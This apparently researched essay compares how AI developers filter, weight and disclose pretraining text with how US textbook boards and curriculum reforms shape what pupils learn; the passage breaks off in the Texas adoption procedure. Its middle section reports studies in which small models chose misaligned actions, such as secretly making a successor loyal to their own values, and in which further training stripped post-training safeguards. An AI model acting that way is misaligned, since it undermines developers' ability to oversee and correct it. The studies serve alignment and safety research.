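# Who should decide what goes into pretraining data: evidence from textbook boards, library challenges and court rulings

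## What pretraining data is and how developers choose it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from examples. A small staff inside each developer (the company or institute that trains the model) currently chooses those examples, mostly in private. Public schools and libraries have fought for a century over whether anyone else should have a say in choosing their materials, and through what procedure. The same question applies to the examples used to train language models.

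Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a collection of text, called a corpus, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the sum, over the whole corpus, of −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it). Only documents in the corpus contribute to that sum, and a document that appears twice contributes twice. In post-training, the developer then uses example conversations and human feedback to turn the pretrained model into an assistant with particular behaviour.

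These corpora are too big for anyone to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top size band on the official form. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Developers therefore choose text indirectly, by writing rules and training filters that software applies to billions of pages. Curation refers to all the choices that determine which text enters a corpus and how much weight it gets.

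Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that curation can greatly affect what a model can do, and that developers often guard their methods as trade secrets for that reason. But when they built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, they released the code and the result of each test. They settled most questions by training small models that were identical except for one curation step and comparing their scores on the same eight benchmarks (standard tests, mostly of common sense and school knowledge). They trained more than 70 models this way.

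To follow one page through the selection process, suppose a local health clinic publishes 300 words for teenagers on sex, contraception and being gay, followed by a list of services, the opening hours and a telephone number.

### Finding and extracting the text

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. A crawler must first reach the clinic's page. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders don't know how the developers' crawlers rank pages or discover new ones. He cites research on crawlers in which such choices led to too much text from older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A small clinic with few incoming links is at a disadvantage. Its staff can use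 a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and another file, called a sitemap, to list the pages they would like crawlers to visit. A sitemap makes a page easier to find, but developers don't have to collect what it lists.

Developers have sometimes left this first choice to internet users. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of the web domains in an open replica of that corpus supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found a geographic imbalance in C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a single snapshot of the web from April 2019. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages, and servers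 in India hosted only about a thirtieth as many. Server location is a rough guide to where authors live, since many foreign sites rent American servers, but India's share is still small for a country with one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world.

A stored web page is largely code, menus and cookie notices, so developers use software to extract the main text. Penedo and colleagues compared Common Crawl's ready-made text files with the output of an open-source extraction program by inspecting both and training a model on each, and they chose the program. If a clinic's website puts advice in drop-down boxes, extraction could unintentionally leave some of it out. Three coarse filters then remove sites on an existing list of adult web addresses, pages that a language detector scores below 0.65 for English, and pages full of repetition. After these filters, FineWeb had about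 36 trillion tokens.

### Duplicates and the shape of a page

Many web pages repeat the same text, and each copy counts again in training, so developers remove duplicates. FineWeb uses MinHash, a technique for finding near-copies without comparing every page with every other. The software lists all the five-word runs on a page and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. The probability that two pages share any given fingerprint is *s*, the proportion of their five-word runs that they have in common. The software sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for three-quarters and over 99.9% for nine-tenths. FineWeb keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates, picked at random, so if a regional health service gives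 forty clinics the same template, only one clinic's page will remain.

The results depended a good deal on how widely Penedo and colleagues searched for duplicates. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting from the newest. This deleted as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots, and models trained on the remaining data barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, as it contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. They then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. As a result, a page that stays unchanged on the web for years can enter the corpus once per snapshot, which unintentionally gives old, stable pages extra weight.

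The next step applies rules about layout. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, looked for those on which the samples differed, tested 16 candidate rules and adopted three. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least a tenth of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the three rules cut about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. None of them concerns subject matter, but a short page with a list of services and a timetable looks rather like the junk they target, so the clinic's page might well be removed at this step. Its staff could at least find out, because the thresholds are public.

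### Blocklists

Other rules do concern subject matter. To remove offensive language from the C4 dataset, its developers discarded every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. It includes the word "sex", so the filter would remove the clinic's entire page, including its opening hours.

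Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but those documents held 21% of the tokens, so they were much longer than average. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages with the words "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual, while the rest were the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

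Their best-known figures are estimates from a statistical model that infers dialect from vocabulary. They estimated that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The exact numbers are unreliable because the model was trained on tweets, and some words on the blocklist may themselves affect which dialect it assigns to a page, which would inflate the gap. It is still plausible that the list removed a larger share of pages in the first two dialects, since it applies regardless of who is using a word or how.

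Filtering methods have multiplied since C4 was created in 2019. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, sorts the ways of removing harmful text into eight strategies. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters over sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. The filters included the C4 word list and the toxicity classifier behind Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, and 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. These percentages don't show how much of the text about each group would be removed, because they exclude sentences that all four filters passed.

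Two linguistics students on the project also read 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is somewhat unreliable because there were only two readers, they agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers had deliberately loaded the sample with sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The evidence that the filters differ from each other seems stronger. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and a third filter, HateBERT, flagged 0.4%. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence on how to examine a wart, but the C4 list did not. A developer who adopts one of these ready-made filters is making a large editorial decision, perhaps without noticing, and the clinic's page could fail one filter and pass another for reasons its writers would be unlikely to guess.

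### From Wikipedia to the textbook

Text that passes the rules still varies widely in quality, so developers rank pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each one. They train the classifier on examples of good text, so someone has to decide what counts as good. For some years, developers counted text as good if it resembled Wikipedia and a few similar sources. CC-100, an early multilingual corpus, consists of text to which a simple statistical model of Wikipedia assigned high probability. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages, and used it to filter Common Crawl.

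Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to local census data. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more urban or better-educated areas. Each of these effects was small. A doubling of home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, was associated with a one-point rise in a school's average score, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic and style had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points and using "I" or "you" subtracted 5, so a short page of advice that addresses teenagers as "you" would tend to score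 lower.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter favours newspapers from richer schools because they are better, by comparing its scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. The filter's scores are therefore a poor measure of accuracy or literary merit, and the researchers conclude that no truly general-purpose corpus exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Outsiders cannot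 repeat the test on the filters that leading developers use today because they do not have access to them.

By 2024 some developers had begun selecting text for its educational value. To make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on this measure. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the scores, applied it to FineWeb and kept every page that scored 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the corpus. Models trained on the subset scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for models trained on FineWeb. The subset also had a larger share of pages on education, history and politics, and a smaller share on business,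 entertainment and travel.

We know almost exactly who decided in this case. A few researchers wrote one prompt and picked one cut-off, and anyone can read both. The clinic's page might do well by this standard if its explanation of contraception counts for more than its timetable.

Developers still use suitability for school as a criterion for choosing documents. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a scorer for primary and grade school education whose cut-off tightens during training, first to the top 50% of documents and then to the top 35%. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned instead from synthetic instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the *Gaperon* experiments, the classifiers that made training more efficient also tended to give higher ranks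 to benchmark questions hidden among ordinary web pages. If developers choose classifiers by benchmark results, and the successful ones favour text that resembles benchmarks, then "quality" partly means that resemblance.

The definitions also select different text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with the one used for OLMo 2 and found that their lists of top 1,000 web domains had only 368 in common. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such filters still help because they remove the worst text, even if what they keep doesn't look much like the examples of good text. If so, the benchmark gains are weak evidence for making fine distinctions among decent pages. Developers can also filter leniently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its developers adapted the same kind of classifier as OLMo 2's but set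 an extremely low threshold, to remove little besides noise.

### Weights and text made to order

After collecting and filtering the text, the developer decides how much of each source to use. GPT-3's mixture, as Dodge and colleagues list it, was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% Reddit-linked pages, 8% for each of two book collections and 3% English Wikipedia. These weights need not be proportional to the sizes of the sources. If training covers *T* tokens in all, and a source of *n* tokens has weight *w*, the model goes through that source *wT*/*n* times. In an invented run of one trillion tokens, an encyclopedia of 10 billion tokens with a weight of 3% gets three passes. A pool of 5 trillion tokens of web pages with the remaining 97% gets about a fifth of a pass, so the clinic's page, even after passing every filter, would have only about a one-in-five chance of being used. Showing a model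 some kinds of text more often than they occur in the collected data is called upsampling.

Developers also add documents written by AI models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and says one purpose is to fill gaps in domains, languages and formats where specialised material is scarce. This is closer to commissioning a book than to selecting one. Someone at the company has to notice that the corpus is short of, for instance, plain advice on sexual health in Polish, decide that the gap is worth filling and write the instructions. The public summary includes neither the instructions nor the resulting documents.

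### What outsiders can see

European and Californian laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Examples include OpenAI's summary and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. The table compares these two with the documentation of FineWeb.

| Decision | Penedo and colleagues on FineWeb | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Google on Gemini 3 Pro |
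|---|---|---|---|
| Web sources | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Common Crawl, no snapshot dates; own crawl, by type of site | Public websites in "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" |
| Filter rules | Code and thresholds | General mention of quality and safety filtering | General mention of quality and safety filtering |
| Definition of quality | Prompt and cut-off for FineWeb-Edu | None | None |
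| Weights | Only one source, so no mixture | None | None |
| Synthetic text | None added | Three named models, plus unnamed specialised ones | Gemini 3 family, possibly internal models too |

The clinic's staff could learn from the last two columns how to keep their page out of future training, but not whether it had already been used or, if it hadn't, which rule excluded it.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the European summaries. Its index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 of them. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 both have a C and a D+. The top grades belong to small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so fuller disclosure is feasible, at least for developers with less to lose from it. AIAL found no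 summary for another 46 models that it thinks need one. AIAL's earlier assessment, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official form asks for domains. Most providers that used Common Crawl had not said which version, so nobody can check whether it included a given page.

Transparency is not clearly improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers, recorded a drop in the average score from 58 out of 100 to 40. Some of the drop may come from new questions and newly included companies, but training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. Their reasons include copyright suits and the fear of giving away trade secrets. Orr argues that even a list of what a corpus contains gives little insight into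 why it is there or how anyone could contest it, and that documentation written after the fact makes a series of improvised decisions look like a plan.

FineWeb's developers published nearly everything about the dataset but decided alone what went into it, and publishing this information doesn't settle who should decide. Three kinds of public institution in the United States have had to answer that question for human learners. In some states, known as adoption states, a state body approves the textbooks for public schools. Library staff select books under a written policy, and libraries hear challenges, which are formal requests to remove or restrict a work. When somebody sues, courts rule on what state bodies and libraries may exclude. All three institutions are slow, and they deal with dozens or thousands of books, while a pretraining filter deals with billions of pages. The comparison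 is still useful because each institution settles who chooses formative content, the material meant to shape what a learner comes to know and assume, for people who had no part in choosing it and may object.

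## What the choice of text changes in models and in pupils

A procedure for choosing training text is only worth having if the choice noticeably changes the finished model. It might not, because a corpus contains trillions of words and developers adjust the model's behaviour again in post-training. The best test is to train several models that differ only in their text and compare them, which a few research groups have now done. Economists have found a similar experiment in schools, where pupils a year apart studied different material.

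### Writing about AI

Pretraining corpora include a great deal of science fiction and technical safety writing about AI systems that deceive or turn against their makers. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave badly, and then behave that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining*.

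The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. The first corpus was unfiltered. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from the second, including fictional characters such as HAL 9000, using a blocklist. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. They left the third and fourth corpora unfiltered but added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of all tokens. These were news articles, research papers, stories and film summaries about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI took the harmful option in the third corpus and the good one in the fourth, often after considering the alternative in the latter case.

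The researchers then tested each model on 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The second option is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers based the other 1,503 on AI safety textbooks and generated no documents about them, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

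| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and almost all of the effect carried over to the held-out scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations, while the synthetic documents included worked examples of turning down a tempting option. The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weaker. Removing them helped, but the blocklist also removed much harmless writing about AI, and adding more bad stories made no difference to results on the held-out scenarios.

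A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is not much evidence of a tendency to misbehave. The result is better read as evidence that a small amount of text can create a strong tendency where there was hardly any. The test is also limited because an AI model wrote all the scenarios in the same format, so a model could do well just by recognising which answer sounds like a well-behaved AI. Choosing between two sentences is also very different from working for hours with tools, which models this small can't do. Each corpus got only one training run, because a run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Luck might therefore explain the difference between 45% and 51%, though it is unlikely to explain the much larger one between 45% and 9%.

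Developers can add the good documents very late in pretraining. When the researchers saved them for the last 1% and used about a tenth as many, 15.2% of the model's choices after post-training were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when they spread the documents throughout pretraining. A rule that covered only a developer's main web crawl would miss such a late addition. The models trained with good documents did slightly worse on general ability, scoring 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests.

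### Removing knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used filtering to keep a model from learning certain facts. They asked whether an open model, which anyone can download and retrain, could be made safer by leaving out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and dropped every pretraining document that contained two or more of them, about 8.4% of the total. Tice and colleagues built on the unfiltered model from this study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

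The researchers tested the models with questions that are harmless in themselves but tend to go together with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they used a stricter version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Those safeguards broke down even under further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

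A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if the prompt included one, so filtering offers little protection when the model can search for the same material. The word list was also crude, as the C4 blocklist was. When the researchers added a trained classifier as a second check in the last stage of pretraining, it cleared nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged.

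Filtering seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. When other groups removed toxic text from a corpus, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a developer can remove a precise fact because it depends on a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular knowledge. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this hypothesis fairly well, since their filter reduced misaligned choices but good examples reduced them much more.

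### State media and political leanings

Governments can fill the web with their own text and so influence a corpus without approaching any developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies of this, five of them on China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

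In the first study, researchers searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived largely from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

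Outsiders can't search a commercial corpus this way, so for the second study the researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and prompted commercial models with the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state-media phrases were therefore very probably in the models' training data.

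Only the third study tests whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 random web pages answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

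Because the researchers controlled the text, this is good causal evidence for Llama 2. The effect would probably be smaller in a commercial model, where the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Tice and colleagues found that text added late in pretraining changes the pretrained model more than text spread throughout.

The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China. When an AI model did the judging, the figure was higher for larger models, reaching 88.2% for Claude Opus, and questions from real users gave the same pattern.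 American companies made all these models, so China's rules on its own developers' training data can't explain the difference.

The comparison shows that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Even Chinese writers with no ties to the state may write more favorably about China than English-speaking writers do. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* similarly treats training data, supported languages and moderation policies as separate routes of influence that are hard to tell apart from outside.

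In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a repeat of the audit on GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, which found the same pattern. This is a correlation, and countries with a censored press differ from others in other ways, including how much people publish online. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive and argue that state influence on training text is the best explanation of all six results. That seems reasonable, although the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

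The evidence for American politics is similar but weaker. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected web documents on the issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases and had an AI model rate how far each document supported the ruling. They also prompted eight language models for an opinion on each case. The opinions from two versions of OLMo correlated with those in their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. For most of the models, the opinions did not correlate significantly with those of surveyed Americans.

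With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.80. Several models from other companies also correlated with Dolma, perhaps because most large English corpora have similar political leanings, so the match can't be attributed to one corpus. Llama 3 70B's correlation was 0.53 with its approximate corpus and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be noise. These figures are consistent with models absorbing political leanings from their text, but they would be weak evidence without the Llama 2 experiment.

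### Whether post-training overrides the corpus

Almost nobody uses a pretrained model without post-training. If post-training can set an assistant's behaviour regardless of what was in the pretraining data, then disputes over that data are about effects that the developer later overrides.

Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all four models the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Even with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with good documents. The gap narrowed from 36 points before post-training to 25 afterward, so most of it remained.

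After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, even though it had started out worse. Tice and colleagues think that exposure to more of the bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. If they're right, a curator who removes such text for safety could make post-training harder.

This was a fairly weak test of the objection. Most of the safety examples in the post-training dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and training on a written set of principles, both of which leading developers now use. A company that used its full post-training on these scenarios might well close the gap.

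The commercial models in the audits, including GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had been through their companies' own post-training, but their answers still differed by language. Perhaps no developer had tried to remove the difference, and Waight and colleagues note that companies could do so with extensive further training. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' political views and their post-training data.

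Post-training probably overrides the corpus where a developer aims it at a specific behaviour, but leaves much of the corpus's influence in place elsewhere. The picture is clearer for knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues showed that post-training mostly hides a model's knowledge, and modest further training can bring it back. The objection is therefore strong against trying to govern an assistant's manners, or its answers on well-known controversies, through the corpus alone. It is much weaker for the model's knowledge and for attitudes that nobody has thought to check.

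### What lessons change in pupils

The best evidence on textbooks also comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, provinces switched to a new high school politics curriculum in different years. The government had openly said it wanted to shape pupils' political views. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009, some under the old curriculum and some under the new.

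The researchers estimated the equation *y* = γ + δ + β*N* + ε. Here *y* is a student's answer, γ is whatever students who started high school in the same year have in common, and δ is whatever students from the same province have in common. *N* is 1 for students who had the new curriculum and 0 for the rest, and ε is everything else. In effect, β is the change in attitudes between year groups in provinces that switched, minus the change between the same year groups elsewhere. This difference is the effect of the curriculum, provided that nothing else affected one year group but not the one just before it.

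The new curriculum moved students' views on government, political institutions and the economy by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, in the direction the government wanted. Students trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were warier of free markets. The median persuasion rate, which is the share of students who adopted a view among those who would not otherwise have held it, was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the measures. Earlier research had put the rate for Fox News at about 3% to 8%.

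The curriculum didn't achieve everything the government wanted. It had no significant effect on national or ethnic identity, or on political behaviour such as voting. The government had hoped to raise support for protecting the environment, but that support either fell slightly or didn't change. Students' trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations stayed the same, which suggests that the lessons changed opinions of the officials they described and didn't just make students more trusting in general.

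Students in an authoritarian state may have given the answers they thought safe. Cantoni and colleagues reply that the survey was confidential and that students were willing to criticize their rulers, with 65% rating their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale. The sample is a bigger problem, because only 18.6% of those invited answered, and all of them were at one elite university. A follow-up survey of 347 students who had not answered the first time found effects in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures, only slightly more than the six expected by chance, although the results on government and the economy were close to the originals.

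Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, applied a similar design to the United States. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded coverage of evolution in their science standards, which set out what public school pupils should learn, and 15 reduced it. Arold compared adjacent year groups using a national school test, a long-running survey of adults' opinions and a large census survey that records occupations.

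Pupils with fuller coverage answered more questions on evolution correctly at the end of high school and were more likely to accept it as adults. In a summary for Education Next (2022), Arold put the difference in acceptance between comprehensive coverage and none at 33 percentage points. The chance of working in the life sciences rose by 23%, but from a very low base, so the increase amounts to four more people in every 10,000.

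The 33-point figure compares the two ends of the scale, so a state that moved only part of the way would presumably see a smaller effect. The figure is still much larger than the Chinese results. Evolution is probably easier to teach than trust in officials because it is a single scientific claim with a great deal of evidence behind it. It is also reassuring that Arold found no effect of the reforms on pupils at private schools, which the standards don't bind, or on knowledge of other science, religious belief or political attitudes.

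### How the two kinds of evidence compare

The experiments on models were much better controlled than the school studies. Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. decided exactly what text each model got, whereas Cantoni et al. and Arold had to argue that nothing else changed between neighbouring year groups. But the school studies come closer to what people care about, because they measured people years after the lessons, and Arold even looked at the jobs they took. Nothing comparable exists for models, because the controlled experiments used small ones and the audits of commercial assistants can't isolate the effect of the text. It is well established that a change of text can change a model, but much less certain how much of a leading assistant's behaviour the choice of text explains.

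The sizes of the effects can't be compared directly. A pupil learns from parents, friends and the internet as well as a textbook, while a pretrained model learns only from its corpus, so the choice of text might matter more to the model. But a developer can retrain a model more thoroughly than a school can retrain a pupil.

In both models and pupils, the effects were mostly limited to the subject of the text. Lessons on evolution did not change religious belief, and removing text on biological weapons did not reduce general knowledge. Text also did not always have the intended effect, as the Chinese government found with its teaching on the environment. Anyone who chooses text for its effects, whether a state board or an AI company, should test whether it has them.

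These studies all examined changes to a whole curriculum, a state's standards or at least 0.1% of a corpus, and none tested the effect of a single book or web page. Leaving the clinic's page out of a corpus of trillions of tokens would almost certainly make no measurable difference, but leaving out every page that contains the word "sex" could. The C4 blocklist removed about as large a share of documents as O'Brien and colleagues removed to keep a model from learning about a whole field.

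## How state boards approve textbooks

Nineteen US states are adoption states, where a state body publishes a list of approved textbooks. In the other 31, local school districts choose books by their own criteria. A state board usually rules on a whole course at a time, so its decisions are closer in scale to the curriculum changes that affected pupils in China and in American biology classes than to the removal of one library book.

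States differ in how binding their lists are. According to *What Role Do States Play in Selecting K-12 Textbooks?*, which two RAND researchers wrote for the National Association of State Boards of Education, districts in Tennessee, Rhode Island and Nevada must use an approved book or apply for a waiver. New Mexico's list is only a recommendation, and Wyoming forbids its state board to list approved materials. About half the states had adoption laws until shortly before 2015, when the publishers' association counted 19, as Gewertz reported in *Textbook Authority Shifting From States to Districts* (2015). The total has since held roughly steady, but some legislatures have taken back control of particular subjects. By 2022, 12 states required districts to choose state-approved reading materials.

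States began adopting textbooks in the decades after the Civil War. Southern politicians distrusted histories written for Northern publishers. Reformers elsewhere wanted to stop publishers' agents from bribing local officials and to hold down prices for parents, who had to buy the books at the time. California went furthest, with voters amending the constitution in 1884 so that the state would compile and print its own schoolbooks.

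### From standards to purchase

To adopt textbooks, state officials first turn the state's content standards for each grade into a scoring rubric, then call for books in a subject. Publishers submit complete courses, including the teacher's guides. Reviewers, mostly teachers, check how much of the standards each course covers, look for factual errors and write a report. The public can read the books and comment, and publishers can correct or defend them. A board then votes on which books go on the list that districts buy from.

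Texas rebuilt its textbook approval procedure with House Bill 1605 of 2023. Previously, the State Board of Education had to call for new books in each main subject every eight years. It can now review any subject every year. The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) sets out the current procedure in 58 steps. The agency drafts the rubric, collects comments on it and sends it to the board for approval. Separate panels judge the materials' quality and their suitability, which means compliance with state laws and rules on content. Board members cast the final vote and also have a large say in who does the scoring. They nominate and rank the suitability reviewers, and they can re-rank or veto applicants for the quality panels.

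Publishers can't contact reviewers once the panels are in place, but they can appeal. If the initial review finds that a course covers at least 75% of what approval requires, its publisher may add content to fill the gaps. Any publisher may contest its scores on up to a quarter of the quality indicators. The commissioner, who heads the agency, then makes recommendations, which the board doesn't have to follow. In November 2026, the board approved two sets of fine arts materials that the commissioner had not recommended, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards*.

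Texas school districts get an extra $40 per pupil each year that they can spend only on approved materials, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 1605 FAQs* (2025). With about 5.5 million pupils, that comes to about $220 million a year. Districts also get up to $20 per pupil to print Bluebonnet Learning, a set of lessons that the state developed. The agency runs the reviews in which these lessons compete with commercial ones. The agency's *SBOE Approved and Proposed Rejected Instructional Materials List* (2025) lists 109 main courses that the board approved in November 2025, 19 of which were Bluebonnet.

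Until recently, Texas districts could buy textbooks that weren't on the state board's list. They can still buy books on which the board has taken no action, but the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100*, passed in 2025, forbids any district to use rejected materials from the 2026–27 school year, even if it pays with local funds. Before it rejects materials, the board must give the publisher at least 45 days to revise them. The board may also order a review of materials that nobody submitted, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Release of RFIM for IMRA Cycle 2026* (2025), so publishers can't avoid the risk of rejection by not submitting.

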